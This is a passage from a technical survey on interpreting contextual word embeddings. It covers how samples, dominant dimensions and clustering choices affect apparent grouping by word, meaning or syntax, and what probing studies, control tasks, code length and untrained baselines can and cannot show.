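Even then, the main evidence should come from the original space. The simplest measures are the silhouette score of the chosen labels and the share of nearest neighbours with the same label. In the example with 100 added to the squared distances, the silhouette score is only 0.015, yet all of a token's nearest neighbours belong to its own group. It is best to report both measures, because a reader who saw only the silhouette score could conclude that there were no groups, and one who saw only the neighbour share could conclude that the groups were far apart.

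A separate score can measure how faithful the plot is. If Nᵢ is the set of token i's k nearest neighbours in the original space, and Mᵢ is the same set on the page, then

neighbour preservation = average over i of |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

where |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| is the number of neighbours that appear in both sets. This is the measure behind Kobak and Berens's figure of 13%. A low value doesn't rule out real clusters, but it does rule out conclusions about individual neighbours.

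Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect by chance. For claims about syntactic role, it is better to shuffle them only among tokens of the same word. If "bank" is the subject in 40 of its 100 occurrences, then 40 of those 100 tokens, chosen at random, get the label "subject". Every word keeps its usual mix of roles, but the labels no longer match the sentences. If tokens with the same label are still just as close together, their closeness came from word identity, not from the role of each token in its sentence.

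Another baseline is an untrained model of the same design, since its vectors already differ by word and position. If clusters appear equally clearly without training, they can't be evidence of anything the model learned. Chi and colleagues plotted an untrained model and still found clusters, though these formed around particular words.

Early exaggeration in t-SNE behaves much like spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups from a table of pairwise similarities. Linderman and Steinerberger therefore warn against treating agreement between the two methods as independent confirmation.

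## How the sample, the distance and the clustering method change the result

Measuring distances in the original embedding space avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot, but the result still depends on the researcher's choices. The choice of tokens matters most, because it can make the same embeddings appear to group by word, by meaning or by grammatical role.

### Which neighbours are available

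Suppose that the squared distance between two tokens is the sum of three parts: 9 if they are different words, 4 if they differ in meaning and 1 if they differ in role. These are the distances from "bank" in "The bank raised its fees":

| Candidate | Word | Meaning | Role | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" in "She sat on the bank" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| "lender" in "She owed money to the lender" | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
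| "storm" in "The storm raised the waves" | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| "storm" in "She drove into the storm" | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

The same embeddings can look arranged by word, meaning or grammatical role, depending on which words are in the sample. With all four candidates included, the nearest neighbour is the other "bank", so the embeddings look arranged by word. Removing that "bank" makes "lender" the nearest neighbour, and the embeddings look arranged by meaning. Removing "lender" as well makes the nearest neighbour the "storm" that is a subject, and they look arranged by grammatical role.

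Adding tokens has the opposite effect. If the sample contains many more occurrences of "bank", the nearest neighbours of each one will all be other occurrences of "bank". If the sample contains only "bank", the largest differences will be between senses. If every "bank" is also a financial one, the occurrences will differ only in their role in the sentence.

Studies of single words and studies of matched sentences can reach different answers without contradicting each other because their samples differ. The maps of "die" and "class" in BERT include only one word each, so word identity can't separate the points and differences in sense are easier to see. The syntax twins in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment share a grammatical pattern but not their words or meanings, so syntax is the main thing that could make them alike. Neither finding shows how much sense or syntax affects the vectors compared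 with word identity.

In *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, Chen and Yavaş (2026) chose nouns of ten types, such as food, animal and location, and took 10 to 16 sentences for each noun. They then found each token's ten nearest neighbours, excluding other occurrences of the same noun. In ordinary sentences, 63% of BERT's neighbours had the same type as the query, compared with roughly 10% expected by chance. This is good evidence that different words group by meaning. But each token had at least nine other occurrences of the same noun, which could have taken nearly all ten places if they had been included.

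When Chen and Yavaş hid the noun from BERT and used the vector at the hidden position, 39% of neighbours still had the same type as the noun, so some of the grouping could come from similarities between the sentences. They also examined sentences such as "I finished the pizza", where the verb normally goes with an activity but the noun is a food. With the noun visible, 50% of neighbours shared the noun's type and 17% had the type that the context suggested. With the noun hidden, the figures were 18% and 36%. When the noun was visible, it therefore affected the type of the neighbours more than the context did.

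Excluding candidates also changes the level expected by chance, which makes raw percentages hard to compare. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on representations of images and text, reports enrichment, which is the share of matches among a query's neighbours divided by the share in a stated set of eligible candidates. If 2% of the candidates are the same word as the query and 20% of its neighbours are, the enrichment is 10. The maximum is 50, when every neighbour is the same word. In the paper, the maximum is 52.3 for neighbours that are the same word, but only 8.0 for neighbours from the same word family once the word itself is excluded, so an enrichment of 6 would be weak in the first comparison and strong in the second.

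### When a few dimensions decide the distance

A distance computed from thousands of numbers may depend on only a few of them. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They could do this because cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

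A large contribution to the average does not always affect the neighbours. If a coordinate is about 100 for every token, it raises all the similarities by a similar amount, which the correction for anisotropy can remove. A coordinate that varies widely between tokens does more harm, because it can determine which tokens are close. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and calculated how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining dimensions could explain:

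| Model | Input layer, one removed | Last layer, one removed | Last layer, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 99.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 99.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Removing one of the 768 dimensions in XLNet's last layer makes the similarity of two tokens almost unrelated to what it was with all of them. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

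The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for other tokens. This may partly explain why Wang and Zhang found that words at the start of a sentence have unusually similar vectors.

A simple remedy is to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its mean μ over the sample and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

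z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardising each dimension can change a vector's nearest neighbour. In a sample of the four vectors (100, 1, 0), (100, 0, 1), (−100, 1, 0) and (−100, 0, 1), the first vector's nearest neighbour is the second, and the third points in almost the opposite direction. Standardising turns them into (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The first vector's cosine similarity is now −1/3 to the second and 1/3 to the third, so the third is its nearest neighbour.

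Standardising brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer of the four models. After standardising, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, although they had seemed to represent meaning badly before. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences for this test, so it doesn't show how standardising affects the neighbours of single tokens.

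The largest coordinate values differ greatly between newer models. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama 3 8B were only 30 to 40. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models on judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. In nine of them, one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and in GPT-2 it held 41%. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance from these nine models raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the correct answers from 0.32 to 0.42. Doing so slightly worsened the results in the other ten models, so their leading directions must have carried useful information. Parupudi's vectors represent whole sentences, but the models include Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, whose token vectors are likely to have similar problems.

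Dominant dimensions can carry useful information. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values in the last layer of each of eight newer models. Setting all 38 to zero in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%. In most of the models, these dimensions made common words such as "the" more likely to be predicted. Standardising is therefore safer than deleting these dimensions, because it keeps their information but stops them from outweighing the rest.

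Dominant dimensions probably didn't produce the same-word neighbours that Osman and colleagues found in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B. A coordinate that responds to position or punctuation can't separate 5,000 nouns, so it would be more likely to hide grouping by word than to create it. But in the last layers, dimensions tied to the next word might have pushed tokens of the same noun apart and contributed to the decline in same-word neighbours. Repeating the count with standardised vectors would test this.

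### Two ways of forming clusters

K-means looks for the division into k clusters that minimises the total squared distance between the tokens and the centres of their clusters. Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up. Every token starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's rule, a common version, it chooses the merger that adds least to the same total:

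increase = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) ‖c₁ − c₂‖²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two clusters, and c₁ and c₂ are their centroids. The mergers form a tree, and the researcher can stop at any number of clusters.

Liétard and colleagues point out that k-means assumes clusters that are nearly round and similar in size. This assumption can distort the result because word frequencies are very uneven. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), a study of recorded speech in three languages, found that agglomerative clustering recovered word types better than k-means did. In written text, k-means might split thousands of tokens of "of" among several clusters and put many rare nouns into one. Both errors would make word identity seem to matter less than it does.

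Agglomerative clustering needs far more memory than k-means because it usually requires the distance between every pair of tokens. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), it used 229 gigabytes to cluster 200,000 tokens from Qwen2.5-3B and failed on larger samples. K-means handled 500,000 tokens with 17.5 gigabytes. Neither method always gives more coherent clusters. Yu and colleagues had language models rank the clusters from three methods, including one of their own. On Llama 2's embeddings, k-means came first for news articles and last for a collection of online comments.

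### What the clusters in BERT have in common

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues used Ward's rule to divide about 210,000 tokens of news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer. To keep the sample small, they left out function words such as "the" and all words that occurred more than ten times. A cluster of average size has 210 tokens, so it must contain at least 21 different words. The study can therefore show what the different words in a cluster have in common, but not whether embeddings group mainly by word.

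Three annotators examined 279 of the last layer's clusters and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological (about the forms of words) and one syntactic. These label counts are weaker evidence for grouping by meaning than they seem, because they don't show how many clusters received each kind of label. Meaning can be divided very finely, and the annotators had separate labels for topics such as ice hockey and football.

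Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing tags and word lists. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. These are the main results for the last layer:

| Category | Clusters that match |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 29.7% |
| Capitalisation | 22.9% |
| Semantic tags | 9.6% |
| Grammatical category (CCG) | 8.7% |
| Place in a phrase | 6.3% |
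| WordNet category | 3.9% |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% |
| Shared string of letters | 2.0% |

Part of speech now comes first, although the clusters come from the same layer. The rows overlap, so we can't add them up into lexical, syntactic and semantic shares. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences would match several rows, and an annotator would also label it as related to football and Germany.

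Clusters of words that share strings of letters were most common at the input and declined in later layers. Clusters that match parts of speech, semantic tags and grammatical categories were most common in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet fell after the middle layers. Dalvi and colleagues looked words up in WordNet without regard to the sentence, so we would expect fewer matches as the vectors reflect more context, whether or not meaning fades.

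*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to seven models, with 25,000 words and ten occurrences of each. Averaged over layers, 13% to 26% of clusters matched a part of speech, 7% to 16% a semantic tag and 11% to 21% a WordNet category. At most 14% matched a grammatical category. Between 28% and 56% of clusters matched nothing on the researchers' lists. Many of these unmatched clusters combined several properties, such as different forms of verbs with related meanings, so it makes little sense to class them as only semantic or only grammatical.

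Occurrences of the same word can also fall into different clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which uses the same method, shows several clusters for different uses of "trump".

### Newer models and automatic labels

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, clustered token vectors from two left-to-right models. They took 100,000 tokens from every layer, used UMAP to reduce each vector to 50 numbers, and grouped the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. A language model then labelled each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. Syntactic clusters were about as common as semantic ones in Llama 3.1 8B (45.1% and 45.7%) and more common in Qwen3-8B (53.2% and 39.8%). Specht and colleagues conclude that syntax dominates the clusters through most of the network. The syntactic share stayed high through the first half of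 Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then fell as mixed clusters became more common.

The trend in BERT was different, with grammatical matches most common in the middle and upper layers. The models may differ, but the studies also used different samples and labels. Specht and colleagues didn't limit how often a word could occur, and they required at least 50 tokens per cluster, so "the" could easily fill a cluster of its own, while a noun with ten occurrences could not. Their labelling scheme also had no category for word identity, so a cluster containing only "the" would have to go under one of the other four labels. If the labelling model labelled it syntactic, grouping by word would appear in the results as grouping by syntax.

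HDBSCAN also leaves out tokens that don't belong to a dense region. Across the models in the study, it assigned about 65% of tokens to clusters in early layers but only about 40% in later ones, so the percentages for the later layers exclude most tokens.

Results for programming languages favour syntax much more strongly. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used k-means to form 350 clusters from CodeBERT, a model of program code, and 328 of them matched a syntactic tag at the 90% threshold. But a keyword such as "public" has much the same grammatical function wherever it occurs, so grouping by word alone would produce many of these matches. Sharma and colleagues left out tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times because they dominated the clusters, which suggests that word identity strongly affects clustering in this model too.

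### The number of clusters

Choosing fewer clusters can merge clusters that each contain one word's tokens into a cluster of nouns and a cluster of verbs. Suppose embeddings had one coordinate, with all tokens of "bank" close to 0, "lender" close to 2, "raised" close to 10 and "lowered" close to 12. If each word has the same number of tokens, Ward's rule gives one cluster per word when we ask for four clusters, and a noun cluster and a verb cluster when we ask for two.

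Among BERT's clusters, Dalvi and colleagues found one of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for sums of money. The two were next to each other in the clustering tree, so with fewer clusters they would have merged into a single group of numbers. The merged group would have reflected their shared part of speech and hidden the difference in meaning.

The number of clusters varies greatly between studies. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) used only 50 for samples of 75,000 to 250,000 BERT vectors, so the average cluster held at least 1,500 tokens. The three students who tried the paper's tool found clusters for parts of speech, dates and broad topics such as religion, as we would expect from clusters that large.

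Sajjad and colleagues found automatic methods for choosing the number of clusters unhelpful. The silhouette score favoured ten clusters, while another method kept favouring more and produced many clusters with fewer than five words. They settled on 1,000 and found similar trends across layers with 600. This suggests that the trends don't depend much on the choice between these numbers, but both are far too small to test grouping by word, since the sample has 25,000 words and each would need its own cluster.

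### Purity and chance

Purity, the share of tokens that have their cluster's most common label, depends on which property the labels describe. In the example with one coordinate, purity for part of speech is 100% with either two or four clusters, while purity for word identity is 50% with two clusters and 100% with four. Someone who checked only part of speech might conclude that the embeddings are grouped by grammar, even with four clusters, when each cluster contains tokens of only one word.

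Purity also needs a chance baseline. If 60% of tokens are nouns, large random clusters will be about 60% nouns, so they will have a purity of about 0.6. One way to correct for this is

adjusted purity = (purity − chance) / (1 − chance)

A purity of 0.8 then becomes 0.5, or halfway from chance to a perfect score.

The baseline purity is higher for small clusters. If 60% of tokens are nouns and the rest are verbs, two random tokens have the same label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The average purity of random pairs is therefore 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76. Clusters of one token always have a purity of 1. A fair baseline should keep the sizes of the real clusters and shuffle the labels.

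Small clusters also make the 90% threshold easy to reach. In an example from Sajjad and colleagues, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". With the same mix of nouns and verbs, 52% of random pairs would pass the threshold, but only about 5% of random clusters of ten would. For clusters of around 200 tokens, which is typical of the BERT studies, the probability is practically zero, so chance can't explain most of the part-of-speech matches in BERT.

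The words' usual parts of speech might explain why clusters match parts of speech, and a comparison with random clusters doesn't test for that. A better comparison is with clusters of the model's static embeddings, which contain no information from the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues found few part-of-speech matches at BERT's input and many more in its middle and upper layers, so the matches seem to depend on more than the words alone.

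## What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that a property can be worked out from the embeddings. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the property can often also be worked out from the words alone or from the vectors of an untrained network.

For grammatical role, the usual argument from a probe to a claim about embeddings goes like this:

1. A probe predicts the roles of tokens that were not in its training data.
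2. It does this from information about role in the vectors, not by recognising each word and giving the role that the word usually has.
3. Because of what the model learned, the vectors make this information easier to extract than the bare sentence does.
4. Therefore the embeddings encode grammatical role.

The first premise is a measurement, and the next two are disputed. Even if both are true, it doesn't follow that the embeddings are arranged mainly by role.

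### Recognising the word or reading its role

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to check for memorising not only in part-of-speech probes but also in probes that find each word's head in the dependency tree. In the control for heads, each word type received one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. "Bank" might always attach to the last word, for example. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

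| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity | Heads | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for heads) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their embeddings' coordinates. The selectivities for heads are not directly comparable with those for part of speech, because choosing among three rules is easier than choosing among 45 tags.

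A small example shows how two probes with the same accuracy can differ so much in selectivity. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, 0 for "bank", 2 for "lender", 10 for "raised" and 12 for "lowered". A probe with one cut-off, at 6, separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly, and so does a probe with three cut-offs. If "bank" and "raised" are instead labelled A, and "lender" and "lowered" B, one cut-off gets at most three of the four words right, while three cut-offs get all four. The selectivity is therefore 25 points for the probe with one cut-off and 0 for the probe with three, although the embeddings are the same.

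With ELMo's 1,024 numbers per vector and 45 tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. The linear probe has enough weights to separate nouns from verbs, but not to learn an arbitrary tag for every word. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right, but its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't have this effect.

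The objection to this method is that memorising words isn't a fault. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that people also have to learn words one by one, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5% of random tags and about 94% of real ones right, and it needed vectors that identify the word to do so.

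Barez and colleagues conclude that low selectivity leaves the source of the probe's success unknown. It doesn't show that role is missing from the embeddings.

A probe could have high selectivity, meaning that it predicts real tags much more accurately than random ones, without using the sentence. For example, a linear probe could label "harbour" a noun because its static embedding resembles those of other nouns, even if the probe hasn't memorised the word. Comparing real tags with random ones doesn't rule this out, because similar words get unrelated random tags.

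A better control keeps the real labels and breaks only their link to the sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the unshuffled labels. The equivalent for grammatical role is to shuffle the roles among tokens of the same word, as in a test of nearest neighbours.

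### The same information in a different form

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between "the embedding encodes syntax" and "the probe learned the task". They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the measure that Voita and colleagues used for words and clusters. The mutual information between a label T and a vector R is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), in bits, where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known. This uncertainty can't be calculated exactly, but a probe's expected loss in bits is never lower than it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the label, and a probe with a lower loss gives a higher bound. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex.

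The same approach leads to an awkward conclusion. Processing a sentence S can't add information about its syntax, so for any model f,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

If different sentences always get different vectors, one can in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the embeddings contain exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would then do equally well on BERT's vectors, the text itself or any reversible scrambling of the text, so we could learn something about the language from its score but nothing about BERT.

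The assumption of unique vectors is reasonable for BERT. It fails for single tokens in a left-to-right model, because their vectors don't depend on later words, but the argument still applies to all the vectors of a sentence together.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText's static vectors in 11 languages. These are the results for English, in bits:

| Task | Uncertainty without vectors | Left with static vectors | Left with BERT |
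|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Type of dependency link | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

For the second task, the probe received the vectors of both linked words. The researchers emphasise that BERT provides at most 12% more information than the static vectors, a figure they get by dividing the 0.55-bit improvement by 4.48. This makes BERT's contribution look small because the words alone are enough to decide most cases. BERT removes 55% of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that the static vectors leave.

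In six languages, the probe did worse at identifying part of speech with BERT than with static vectors. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. A perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, because a vector that identifies the word contains all the information in that word's static vector. The real probes had too little data to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a measure of this.

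### Measuring ease by code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from embeddings by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice has the embeddings and their labels, and Bob has only the embeddings. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted correctly with high confidence takes almost no bits to send.

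At first, Bob has no trained probe. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first block of labels without one, and both of them train the same probe on that block. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks ending at tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ over i from 1 to S − 1 of log₂ pᵢ(labels of tokens tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

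where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ tokens.

Take eight tokens, each labelled "subject" or "not subject". Without a probe, each label costs one bit, for a total of eight. The table shows what the labels might cost if the embeddings make role easy to find, and what random labels might cost:

| Block | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 tokens, no probe | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
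| Next 2 tokens | p = 0.8 each, 0.64 bits | p = 0.5 each, 2.00 bits |
| Last 4 tokens | p = 0.95 each, 0.30 bits | p = 0.6 each, 2.95 bits |
| Total | 2.94 bits | 6.95 bits |

After training on thousands more examples, a probe might predict both kinds of label equally well. The random labels would still have a longer code, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using the tags and control task from Hewitt and Liang and an MLP with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

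| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of "love" also depends on the sentence. But the code for the random tags is 75% longer. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe, the probe was more accurate on the random tags at the input layer for eight sizes, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten.

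A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so it removes units that the probe doesn't need. With embeddings from layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Part of speech is therefore easier to extract than random tags, because it takes fewer examples and a smaller probe.

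The code for random tags also more than doubles in length between the input and layer 2. Since these tags depend only on the word, the word's identity must become harder to extract in higher layers. This fits the other evidence that word identity fades with depth.

### What an untrained network can do

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's success depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's input vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger for finding each word's syntactic head, where a bilinear probe scored 79.9% with the untrained network, compared with 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 84.5% for its second.

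A probe can do well on an untrained network because the network starts from trained word vectors and mixes in information from neighbouring words. The probe itself can then learn what those neighbours imply about the word.

Voita and Titov made a similar comparison by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the input layer with random ones. These are the results for layer 1, with online code lengths again in thousands of bits:

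| Task | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Code, input layer | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7% | 97.8% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of dependency link | 90.3% | 94.0% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |

For part of speech, the difference between the trained and untrained models is as clear from error rates as from code length. Accuracy is 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the untrained one. The error rates are therefore 2.2% and 4.3%, so the untrained model makes nearly twice as many errors, while its code is only 53% longer. Voita and Titov argue that the difference can be seen in code length but not in accuracy, which is only partly true.

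The code lengths also show how much of the benefit of context requires training. For types of dependency link, the trained model shortens the code by 101,000 bits compared with the input layer, and the untrained model shortens it by 69,000, about two thirds as much. For types of phrase, the untrained model achieves 12% of the trained model's saving when the code leaves out the probe's weights and 53% when it includes them, so the two versions of the code length don't always agree. The 12% figure seems to make phrases much better evidence of learned syntax than dependency links are, but the 53% figure weakens that case.

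### Simple or powerful probes

The argument for powerful probes is that simple ones can miss information in the embeddings. The MLP with two hidden layers found 93.9% of heads, compared with 89.0% for the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about syntax trees may be unavailable to a bilinear probe. A small probe also isn't automatically more faithful to the model. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps by combining separate signs of a plural and a name, but Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead.

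The argument for simple probes is that it matters how information is stored, as well as whether it is there. Pimentel and colleagues grant that a simple probe can show whether other systems could easily use the information. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) add an argument based on the design of transformers. Attention copies information between tokens through a linear step, and the final step that scores possible next words is also linear. They prove that if a linear step reads a property, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace in every context, where a linear probe can find it.

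However, their proof assumes that a linear step can recover the property. Other parts of a transformer are not linear. Attention multiplies pairs of vectors to determine where to copy from, and the MLP in each layer can compute complicated functions. A model could therefore use information that no linear probe would find.

The right probe depends on the claim. A powerful probe is better for estimating how much information the embeddings contain, as long as it does better on them than on static vectors and the outputs of an untrained network. A linear probe or a code length is better for showing that the information is easy to extract. A code length reflects both accuracy and effort, though it still depends on the kind of probe used.

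### A readable property need not dominate

Even a near-perfect linear probe doesn't show that a property accounts for much of the variation between embeddings. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe would often succeed on random features. Each output of a large untrained network is an arbitrary function of the input. With enough such functions, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth property, and a linear probe only has to find the weights.

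They showed this with a small network whose inputs depended on two hidden numbers. When the network had about 100 output units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even though the network was untrained.

To measure dominance, they turn the prediction around and predict the vectors from the properties. If z contains the properties and h is a vector, reverse predictivity is

R²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖h − Wz − μ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

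where h̄ is the average vector, and W and μ are the values that give the best prediction. This is the share of variance that Lampinen and colleagues calculated for easy and hard features. For role in the toy embeddings of "bank" and "storm", it is about 1%.

In a version of the simulation with 1,024 output units, linear probes recovered the hidden numbers perfectly from two trained networks. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. For untrained networks, it levelled off at around 0.2.

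A reverse score also can't exceed the share of variance in the r strongest directions, where r is the number of properties, because a linear prediction from r properties can vary in at most r directions. In the toy example, role is a single property and the strongest direction contains 99% of the variance, so role's score of 1% is far below the maximum of 99%.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested models that process images. In drawings of people and animals, a linear probe on the vision model DINOv3 predicted 12 coordinates of their positions with an average R² of 0.88. But the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained one 5%. Training had clearly made position more prominent, though still far from dominant.

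A probe's R² and its reverse predictivity can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Position was easier to read from the larger models but accounted for less of the variation in their representations.

These experiments used only vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work. A low reverse score doesn't mean a property is unimportant, because a model might represent it along a curve or in directions of low variance.

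The closest equivalent for a language model is the work of Shen and colleagues, who reconstructed BERT's vectors from static word vectors and syntactic features. The syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label, depth in the syntax tree and position in the sentence. At every layer, leaving out the static word vectors raised the error more than leaving out the syntactic features did.

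This is some evidence that BERT's embeddings are arranged more by words than by syntax, but the comparison may understate the role of syntax. Static vectors already reflect a word's usual part of speech, so they can supply much of the information that is missing without the syntactic features. Shen and colleagues also warn that a feature set's contribution depends on how rich it is, and a word vector is much richer than a few grammatical labels.

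The same study shows that comparing the accuracies of two probes can be misleading. In a model of speech, one probe identified the speaker 94.5% of the time, and another identified the speech sound 70.3% of the time. Yet the speech sound contributed more than the speaker's identity to reconstructing the model's vectors.

### When a linear probe fails

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. On the standard reading, given in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the place tested. Even this can be too strong, because the probe may have missed a linear pattern.

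The non-linear structural probe is a good example. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe but changed the distance to

d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This function is called a radial basis function, or RBF. The new probe has no extra weights to learn, so it can't owe its success to a larger capacity for memorising.

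On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the RBF probe found more of the syntax tree's edges than the linear probe did in all six languages tested. The share rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one for BERT.

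But the gain in edges doesn't establish this. The RBF probe's distance always increases with ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖, so for the same B, both probes rank word pairs by distance in the same order. The tree with the smallest total distance depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would produce the same trees. The extra edges were therefore already linearly readable, but the original training had not found a matrix that recovers them.

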